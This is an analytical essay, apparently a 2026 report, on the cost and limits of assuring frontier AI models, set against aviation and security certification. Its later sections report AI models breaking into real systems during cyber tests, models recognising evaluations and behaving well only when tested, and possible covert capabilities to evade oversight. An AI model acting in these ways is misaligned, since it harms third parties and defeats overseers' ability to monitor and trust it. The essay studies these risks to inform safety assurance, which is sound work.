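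Every proof depends on that condition. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, and a checker would accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI could write that requirement too, but somebody who knows what the program is for has to notice when it is missing. Klein says that with a machine-checked proof, people need to scrutinise only the specification, the properties claimed for it and the mathematical model of the programming language. As proofs become cheaper, this scrutiny will make up more of the remaining cost.

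Cheap proofs therefore help more with the conventional software around an AI model than with the model itself, because nobody has a specification of harmless behaviour for the model. Proving a 5,000-line guard on an agent's payments correct would cost about $1.2 million to $1.8 million at seL4's rates, and less if an AI wrote the proof. The company would still have to decide which payments the guard should forbid.

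### Whether stricter levels make systems safer

People pay for assurance to have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that no modern airliner accident has come from failed software verification, and that the software-related ones came from wrong requirements, which is encouraging. If airliners fly 50 million hours a year, twenty years without an accident from failed verification would be a billion hours, which by the 3/*r* rule supports a rate of at most 3 per billion hours. With Rushby's 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, the aviation target would allow 100 accidents over the same period. On these assumptions, verification errors have caused far fewer accidents than the target allows for all causes.

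That record does not show that the standards made the software safe. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, conclude in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. Companies that follow a standard may build safe software because they are careful, not because of the standard. Several participants at a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if they didn't have to follow a standard. Assessors also differ in how strictly they apply the rules, and a standard that suited older aircraft may suit more complex or autonomous ones less well.

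These two positions are compatible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe what has happened to airliners, while Graydon and Holloway ask what would have happened under a different standard or no standard. A standard could also improve safety in ways that have little to do with its specific objectives, perhaps by keeping incompetent companies out of the market or giving assessors the power to insist on a safer design.

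Accident counts are a particularly poor way to compare levels. A failure of level C software should not destroy the aircraft, so it should cause few fatal accidents even if it has many more faults than level A software. One proposal at the workshop was to find out whether standards work better at higher levels. Researchers could do this by comparing how often dangerous faults turn up in software built to each level. Companies have the necessary records but are reluctant to release them because they fear helping competitors or inviting lawsuits. Secrecy also kept NIAP from measuring its own results.

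Near misses suggest that accident records make software look better than it is. The National Research Council describes a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005 whose instruments warned both that it was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. A sensor had failed, and a software flaw kept the unit that used it from rechecking the sensor after a restart. That year an Airbus A340 also lost power in one engine after faulty logic left a failing fuel computer in charge, even though a working backup was available. Both aircraft landed safely. The council does not say whether the requirements or the code were at fault, so these cases neither confirm nor contradict Bloomfield and Rushby.

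The council judged that software certification schemes have a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive. Graydon and Holloway report a criticism that the Common Criteria have had little apparent effect on the number of known vulnerabilities. Security may be a harder test of certification than aviation is, because attackers search for whatever the evaluators missed.

The evidence, if it favours any part of the work, favours getting the requirements right. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in code, and the 737 MAX crashes fit that pattern. DO-178C leaves the safety analysis that produces those requirements to other standards. On LOCK, writing the requirements and the formal rules and design uncovered 46 per cent of the leak flaws. The project found the flaws in the requirements and rules before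 programmers had written any code, when they were cheapest to fix.

An extra million dollars may therefore do more good spent on working out what the system should do than on moving its code from level B to level A, but no experiment has compared the two. Graydon and Holloway warn that even a study showing which of two standards works better would not settle which is worth its cost, unless it also measured how much better.

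## What assuring frontier AI costs now and would cost at stricter levels

A frontier developer can pay for outside checks of its work, for its own staff to test and guard the model, or for a more rigorous way of building it. Outside checks are by far the cheapest, and cost almost nothing for a company with Anthropic's income. Building the model as strictly as flight-control software could cost more than such a company earns, though it is unclear whether that standard can be applied to a model.

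### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. An AAL indicates how far readers can trust the auditor's conclusion, whereas aviation's DALs reflect how much harm a failure could do. An auditor could therefore conclude, at the highest AAL, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

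| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its API (the interface that customers' programs use), with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; some red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave; interviews with key staff |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checking whether models hide abilities and whether the audited model is the one in use |
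| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of training runs and releases as they happen |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and physical facilities | Several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections; taking hardware samples apart; rewards for whistleblowers |

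Suppose a company secretly trains a second model without safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's word about what it has trained and will probably never learn of the model. An AAL-2 auditor samples the company's records and assumes the samples are representative, so the auditor can still miss a hidden training run. An AAL-3 auditor compares the company's computing use with its declared training, which should expose any large undeclared run. An AAL-4 auditor also looks for small hidden runs and assumes the company may have tampered with the monitoring.

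Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead. The public version of a model may be well guarded while staff use another version with wider permissions. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it without the filters the auditor tested.

### What $5 million buys

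The paper estimates the costs "with very high uncertainty". An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, though Brundage and colleagues do not think anyone could carry out either yet.

The cost differences between levels are smaller than they look because an AAL-1 audit covers only one system for a short time. A company that releases four major models a year would need four audits, for a total of $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which is already close to the price of continuous oversight. Laboratories charged roughly as much in 2004 to evaluate four ordinary security products at EAL4, at $300,000 to $750,000 each.

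Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish before selling shares in November 2026, give some idea of what a leading developer can pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its revenue for July to September at $16,956 million, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. An audit at $5 million a year would cost 0.007 per cent of that annual revenue. In the same three months, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power that it rented at short notice, a thousand times the annual cost of the audit.

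The estimates for the top levels are probably too low. At an assumed $300,000 per person, $5 million pays for about 17 people and leaves nothing for computing. AAL-4 requires several separate teams, hardware specialists and inspections of data centres. The company's own staff must also find documents, sit for interviews and build secure rooms where auditors can see trade secrets, and it is unclear how much of this the estimates include. Even at twenty times the price, or $100 million a year, assurance would take only 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

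Brundage and colleagues expect audits to become cheaper through automation and the reuse of equipment bought for the first audit. They add that as the stakes rise, auditors may need to spend more on computing, which could cancel the savings.

### The price of one simulated attack

To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, an auditor or developer has to let it try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this and published the results in December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The paper describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or cyber range, whose designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

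OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts, and AISI's blog post on the test gives a median cost of $168 per attempt. Twelve attempts at that price come to about $2,000. Building the network must have cost much more. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts took five months to build it. Five people at an assumed $200,000 a year each would have cost about $400,000 over that time.

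AISI had expected the range to remain useful for a while, but the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI cannot use a range that every new model solves to tell which model is more dangerous, so it now needs a harder one. If models keep improving at this rate, AISI will have to pay for a new range every few months, however cheap the attempts become.

Comparing models with people adds another expense. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for an earlier range called The Last Ones. At an assumed $150 an hour, one expert's attempt would cost $3,000. Ten experts would cost $30,000, fifteen times as much as the 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra.

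Showing that a model can do something dangerous is much cheaper than showing that it can't. Twelve successes in 12 attempts show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's success rate is at least 78 per cent. If the model had failed all 12 times, its success rate could still have been as high as 22 per cent at the same confidence level. At that rate, an attacker paying $168 an attempt would need about 4.5 attempts on average to succeed, for a total of less than $800.

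The 3/*r* rule gives the number of failed attempts needed to support a lower limit.

| Success rate to rule out | Failed attempts needed | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $500 million |

These cost estimates may be too low, because a model that succeeds can stop early, while one that fails may keep going until its budget runs out. The tester also has to spend more than the attacker. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average, but a tester needs about 3,000, all of them failures, to rule that rate out. The tester's attempts must also be as skilful as the attacker's, since 3,000 failures may mean very little if the model was given poor instructions.

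GPT-6.2 Astra's results also make the rest of its safety case more expensive. If a model fails such tests, its developer can argue that it is too weak to cause the disaster, as Buhl and colleagues did for their imaginary model. But if the model succeeds every time, the developer has to show that safeguards will stop people from using the ability and that the model won't use it unprompted.

### Guards that run all day

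OpenAI monitors every public use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model can operate tools, checking for signs that it is acting against the intentions of its users or developer. OpenAI says this has a "significant compute cost". Unlike an audit or a test, monitoring costs more as the model gains customers.

Anthropic's spending suggests how large such a bill might be. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training. It estimated that another $2.7 billion, about 40 per cent of the total, went on inference, the computing that answers customers' queries. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, puts Anthropic's whole bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at $9.863 billion. If inference still takes about 40 per cent, it costs about $15.7 billion a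 year at that quarter's rate.

| Monitoring as a share of inference cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | $160 million |
| 5% | $780 million |
| 20% | $3.1 billion |

How much monitoring adds to costs depends on the monitor's size and how much it reads. A small model that reads only the commands an agent is about to run might add 1 per cent. A model as large as the one it watches, reading everything, would add far more, although reading a text takes less computing than writing it. Sending only suspicious cases to the large monitor would save money, as it does with AI judges, but would carry the same risk of missing some kinds of harm.

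Monitoring is probably the largest part of what a developer would spend on its own testing and safeguards. Here is a rough yearly budget for a company of Anthropic's size that releases four major models a year:

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Additional safety staff | 100 people at $1 million each, including shares | $100 million |
| Test answers | 3 billion per release, with experts reading only what an AI judge flags | $240 million |
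| Simulated attacks | 3,000 attempts on each of ten ranges per release | $20 million |
| Monitoring | 5% of inference | $780 million |

The total is about $1.1 billion, or 1.7 per cent of revenue. With monitoring at 1 per cent of inference, the total falls to 0.8 per cent of revenue, and with monitoring at 20 per cent, it rises to about 5 per cent. The pay figure is a guess, but the staff figure is based on a real case. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work in late 2026.

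Anthropic could afford this, but the expense would noticeably worsen its results. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Another $280 million a quarter would have increased the loss by about half. Some of the $1.1 billion is already included in those results, because Anthropic already tests and guards its models.

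### From an audit to a budget

The most demanding reading of "equal rigour" applies aviation's cost increases to everything the developer spends on research and development. Practitioners estimate that level A software costs roughly 1.5 to 8 times as much as level D. At those ratios, the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research and training in 2025 would have risen by $2 billion to $29 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion that year and was already making a large loss.

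Anthropic has grown so quickly that the 2025 budget is badly out of date. If research and training still take 60 per cent of its computing bill, they cost about $23.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. This extrapolation leaves out researchers' pay.

The last column of the table below shows how much assurance, to be worth its cost, would have to lower the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people. It uses the simple cost-benefit formula, again assuming a value of $10 million per life.

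| What the developer pays for | Yearly cost | Share of revenue | Fall in yearly risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | $5 million | 0.007% | 1 in 2 million |
| Its own testing and safeguards | $1.1 billion | 1.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Research budget at 1.5 times the cost | $12 billion extra | 18% | 1 in 840 |
| Research budget at 8 times the cost | $167 billion extra | 246% | 1 in 60 |

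According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of $8.8 billion. That would pay for increasing the research budget to about 1.4 times its present size. Increasing it to 3.9 times would add a cost equal to the company's entire revenue.

At $167 billion a year, the top of the range, Anthropic's available funds, including the proceeds of its share sale, would last about 16 months. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the share sale raised another $81 billion. Anthropic has already committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing.

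The answer changes so much because an audit fee and a multiplier cover different work. Auditors read what the company has already produced, so their fee depends on how many auditors there are and hardly at all on the model's training cost. Using a multiplier means assuming that the company does all of its development differently, so the cost grows with the whole budget. The same gap exists in older industries. A laboratory could evaluate a security product for a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas strict assurance on LOCK added 26 per cent to all the engineering work. If 26 per cent carried over to Anthropic's research budget, it would come to $6.2 billion a year, which the company's cash flow could just about cover.

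Estimates that safety would cost 0.007 per cent of revenue and that it would cost 246 per cent may both be arithmetically correct, because they can cover different work. Anyone quoting such a figure should state which work it includes.

### Whether the multiplier means anything

In avionics, the multiplier applies to the hours engineers spend writing, reviewing and testing each line of code against its requirements.

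A trained model has no lines in this sense. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic process adjusts until the model does well on its training data. Engineers don't choose individual weights and can't trace them back to requirements. Most of the money goes on computing, and eight times as much computing would produce a more capable model but no better evidence that it is safe. The $167 billion is not an estimate of what a level A model would cost, because nobody knows what work the money would pay for.

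Some stricter checks would require more computing. To find out whether an unwanted behaviour comes from one batch of data, researchers can retrain the model without that batch and compare the two versions. If a standard required one such comparison at full size, it would double the cost of training. A developer could estimate the increase in advance from the number of training runs required. Comparisons between small models would cost much less but provide weaker evidence about the large one.

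The per-line estimates do apply to the conventional software around a model, including the programs that limit what an agent can do, control who can copy the weights, and shut the model down. Suppose this software has 500,000 lines and all of it needs level A rigour. At Rockwell Collins's pace and $100 an hour, it would cost $33 million to $133 million. AI engineers are expensive, but even at $500 an hour the upper figure would be about $670 million, or 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, and the company would not have to pay it every year.

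A developer could therefore afford to build the surrounding software to aviation's strictest level. That would help protect against model theft or an agent that exceeds its permissions. It would help much less with bad advice or dangerous explanations, because no simple program can recognise them.

### What a delay costs

For a fast-growing company, delaying a release can cost more than any of the safety checks. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, each day's delay in releasing it would cost about $19 million, nearly four times the price of the $5 million annual audit. If the release had to wait for a three-week AAL-1 audit, the auditors would charge at most $600,000 and the delay would cost $390 million.

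An audit that runs alongside development may therefore be cheaper overall than a simpler one at the end. An AAL-3 auditor charges more but watches the training from the start, so should need less time before release. Safety cases that begin with the design may have the same advantage, although they involve far more work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would impose another kind of delay. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days to begin with, and an agency could extend the period. The aim is to keep AI from speeding up its own development faster than people can follow. The developer could sell the model in the meantime if it had met the law's other requirements.

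If the company does go on selling it, the company loses research time during the wait but no immediate revenue. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The estimate uses a model of how AI speeds up its own development, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the median case, the wait delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

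Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model, so their similar result is not independent support. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, delays it by 37 days. The delay can exceed the wait because each generation of models helps build the next, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

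Lifland would prefer a longer delay, so he sees a small one as a weakness of the proposal, but a developer worried about the proposal's costs would welcome it.

Keeping the model from customers for 60 to 90 days would be much more expensive. If the model would have added 10 per cent to revenue, Anthropic would lose $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion. The loss would be larger if all of Anthropic's growth came from having the newest model. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third. Delaying that growth by 60 days would have lowered third-quarter revenue by 22 per cent, or $3.7 billion, and delaying it by 90 days would have lowered it by 31 per cent, or $5.3 billion. These two estimates are upper limits, because some of the growth came from new customers for older models.

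How much revenue a company loses by delaying a model depends heavily on whether its rivals wait too. A company that delays alone may permanently lose customers to a competitor. If every developer has to wait, customers have no better model to switch to, so most of the revenue is delayed rather than lost. Users still go without a better model for two or three months, which is a real loss if it would have helped doctors or scientists. This loss to society can be smaller or larger than the company's, so the revenue figures show only whether the company can afford the delay.

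Anthropic has already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend), and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks of Anthropic's research computing costs about $2.7 billion at the rate estimated above, but research continued, so most of that money was not wasted. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

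### Smaller companies and open weights

An audit fee is hardest on small companies because it does not shrink with revenue. The table uses $450,000 for AAL-1, $1 million for AAL-2 and $5 million for a year at the top levels.

| Yearly revenue | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 or AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.5% | 10% | 50% |
| $100 million | 0.45% | 1% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

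A company with $10 million in revenue could barely afford an AAL-2 audit, but it could not afford to train a frontier model from scratch either. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $5 million audit would have added just over 1 per cent to that. The fee is a bigger problem for companies that adapt another developer's model. They could rely on the original developer's evidence, as aircraft makers do when they buy already certified software, but further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so they would have to test those again.

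Testing can cost a small company less if the limit applies to total harm. To keep harmful answers to one a day, a service with a million queries a day needs a rate of one in a million, which takes 3 million test answers to show. A service with a billion queries a day would need 3 billion. This saving is reasonable for harms that add up, such as bad medical advice, but not for catastrophes that need only one malicious user, who could use a small company's service as easily as a large one's.

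Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They pay nothing to monitor copies that run on other people's computers, but their safety cases can't rely on monitoring. Anyone can remove the filters, and the developer can't recall the model if a test missed something. The evidence therefore has to be complete before release, and for the most dangerous uses it has to show that the model is too weak to be useful for them.

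Publishing the weights makes some checking cheaper. Outside researchers can study the model's internals without a contract or a secure room, and can use methods that need the weights, such as importance sampling. They still cannot see the training data, the company's computing records or how it made its decisions unless the company publishes those too, so access to the weights alone doesn't amount to an AAL-3 audit.

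Open-weight developers also benefit from being behind closed ones, because somebody else has usually paid to build the tests. If a closed model of equal ability has been in use for months without serious harm, that is also some evidence that an open one would be safe to release, but the evidence is weak because the closed model had monitoring. The Decoder reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to five months earlier on 70 cyber tasks, though they were further behind on simulated networks. In 2025, AISI found a gap of six to ten months.

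If open-weight models trail by four or five months on Zero Energy, one could break into it in the spring of 2027. AISI warns that the earlier gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability. Testing a model would be cheap, since a dozen attempts cost GPT-6.2 Astra's testers about $2,000. If the model got in, its developer could no longer argue that it was too weak, and would need another argument for publishing the weights or have to keep them private.

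## What frontier AI safety cases cannot yet show at any price

A developer with Anthropic's revenue could pay for almost every check that exists today. Bloomfield and Rushby think its models would still fall far short of aviation's standard. To reach the confidence that a critical system needs, engineers need different ways of building and justifying the system, because doing everyday work more carefully isn't enough. If this is right, spending more on today's methods will soon stop adding much confidence in a frontier model.

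### From a measurement to a useful claim

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measures from what people want to know. For example, avionics engineers may find no errors in MC/DC testing, but they want to know whether the program has any unreachable code (instructions that can never run). A well-understood theory of MC/DC testing connects the test result to the absence of unreachable code.

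A frontier developer may find nothing seriously harmful in 3 million test answers, but it wants to know that the next billion answers, given to real users, will be about as safe. No accepted theory supports inferring one from the other, and even Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that the test queries are representative. Because there is no such theory, Bloomfield and Rushby put little trust in black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming.

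More testing does not supply the missing theory. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure that the tests resemble real use. Ten times as many tests would make the measured rate more precise, but the assessor would still be only 80 per cent sure that the rate applied to real users.

Some arguments avoid this problem by ruling out a failure through design. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, an AI agent can't send e-mail from a computer without a network connection. But that argument is about the computer, not the agent, and it no longer applies once customers want an agent that can send e-mail.

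### The eight steps, tried on a general-purpose model

The table applies the eight steps of traditional safety engineering to an autopilot and to a general-purpose model.

| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | One type of aircraft, flown by trained pilots | Mostly unknown |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a set range | Help with almost any task |
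| 3. Find the hazards | For example, the nose drops without a command | Depend on uses that nobody has listed |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | General rules, such as refusing to help make weapons |
| 5. Check that these cover every hazard | Hard, and the source of aviation's failures | Not possible while step 3 is incomplete |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Engineers write a design | Training sets the weights, and nobody writes a design |
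| 7. Build it and verify it | Engineers compare the code with the design | There is no design to compare it with |
| 8. Argue that all this is enough | Draws on the other seven steps | Has to draw mainly on tests |

Steps 1 to 5 fail because the model has so many possible uses. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications must carry out these steps. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters can describe the setting and look for hazards, such as a summary with the wrong dose. Repeating this for thousands of applications would be expensive, but it could be done with enough money.

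Steps 6 and 7 fail for a different reason, and choosing a narrow use doesn't help. Even at the hospital, nobody can explain in detail how the model turns a letter into a summary, so nobody can show that it will always get the dose right, however much the hospital spends. The hospital can still add a guard that compares every dose with the original letter.

Developers often skip the search for hazards and start from a few worst cases, such as help with biological weapons. Nuclear engineers also design for worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, but they have to justify the choice. Bloomfield and Rushby object that AI companies never explained why the commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul cover these dangers and not others. A minor harm can also become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale.

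A research programme called guaranteed safe AI aims to replace testing with proof. It would combine a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a program that checks the AI against both. Bloomfield and Rushby find that the proposal covers only three of the eight assurance steps. Cheaper proofs would not supply the missing steps, which include hazard analysis, the check on the requirements and the overall safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these the hardest steps and the most likely to fail.

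### When a model recognises the test

Passing a test is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would do serious harm given a real opportunity, and the model then passes a large set of tests that a harmless model would certainly pass.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that this model is dangerous, after it passes |
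|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% |

A dangerous model that always recognises tests and behaves well in them belongs in the bottom row, because its developer pays for the tests and learns nothing from them. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, only the tenth is informative, so the developer needs ten times as many. At ten dollars per answer, supporting a claim of one harmful answer in a million would then cost $300 million instead of $30 million. If the model recognises every test for one kind of harm, those tests will not reveal that harm, however many the developer runs.

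A recent incident shows how hard safety test results are to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models are safer, or that they are better at spotting tests.

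The opposite mistake also happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. An outside company had built the tests, and their instructions falsely described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A break-in under those instructions does not prove that the model would knowingly attack a real target. But in its replay, AISI told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person, and the attack rate did not fall.

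Spending money on more realistic tests should help, and so should looking inside the model for signs that it is treating a task as a test. But a safe test must prevent real harm, so it will always differ from the real situation in some way, and a more capable model is more likely to detect the difference.

### What Anthropic's risk reports could show

Anthropic's published risk reports resemble safety cases, since they set out claims, evidence and known weaknesses. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) argued, among other things, that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Some of the evidence came from a survey about how the company's staff used the model.

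METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

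A better survey would have cost very little, so missing methods did not cause that weakness. But no amount of money would let a developer use the later evidence to decide whether to release a model, because that evidence only appears after release.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Its misalignment section makes eight main claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably could not deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight unnoticed. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because finding no sabotage is good evidence that there was none if a model could not hide it, but very little evidence otherwise.

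Anthropic lists four ways in which this argument could be wrong:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than the company believes.
- They may misbehave only in particular circumstances, in ways that are more harmful and harder to find than expected.

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk of misalignment from very low in its previous report to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

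One of those incidents also counts against the assumption that Anthropic would notice sabotage. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during a test, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. The February report rated the risk from Opus 4.6 without this evidence, and a July search of about 141,000 transcripts also missed the incident. The model had not tried to hide what it did, so Anthropic's failure to find hidden misbehaviour is weak evidence that there is none.

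Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as serious. More computing power therefore closed much of this gap. But Anthropic was relying on Claude to report on Claude, which is safe only if the first claim is true.

Outside reviewers have so far had either limited access or limited freedom to publish. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

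METR saw extensive confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. That threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, and Anthropic says its research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

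Better access did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders cannot try to interpret it better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

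### Evidence that goes out of date

Anthropic published five reports of this kind in under ten months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use in the summer of 2025. In February 2026 the company published both the general report and Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April, with corrections three days later, and the August report came next. METR (2026) also had to repeat its work, reviewing two versions of the February sabotage report written three weeks apart.

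The August report describes the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR's two reviews appeared 14 and 16 weeks after that date, by which time Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing the model, the software around it and the way people use both.

If every update invalidates the old tests, the developer has to pay for new ones each time. A developer that updated its model every week, and each time tested whether at most one answer in a million was harmful, would pay about $1.6 million a year if a computer could judge the answers and $1.6 billion if experts had to. It could easily afford automated judging, but expert judging would exceed the whole yearly budget estimated earlier for a large developer's testing and safeguards.

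Developers can save money by reusing evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the pilot's conclusion was meant to cover future models within a stated scope. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes, with a review of management once or twice a year, a review at each release, and constant automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour. But somebody has to judge that a new model is similar enough to the old one for the evidence to apply, and Anthropic warns that relevant abilities may change suddenly.

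Repeating a test also becomes less informative over time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of its models' research ability no longer detect improvements, because the models already score near the top. Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. After such a change, part of the old argument supports a claim the company no longer makes.

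### What auditors cannot do yet

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits and could be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and said AAL-4 appeared infeasible. But they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

The higher levels need tools that are not ready. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor needs records of computing use that the company can't falsify and, at AAL-4, hardware that provides proof of what it has run. Brundage and colleagues call keeping such records technically challenging. Anthropic and AISI have tested a system that lets a developer and an evaluator work together without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small models not in commercial use.

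A company that wants an AAL-4 audit cannot get one by offering a higher fee. It could pay for research on the missing tools, but with less certainty about what the money will buy.

Access has improved since January. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. This is a step towards AAL-3, which also requires several accredited auditors and payment from someone other than the audited company.

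Brundage and colleagues say that even a successful AAL-3 audit could miss weaknesses common to the whole industry, such as unknown flaws in the best available alignment techniques. An auditor may confirm that a company took every measure in its safety case even though nobody knows whether those measures are enough.

### Greenblatt's forecast

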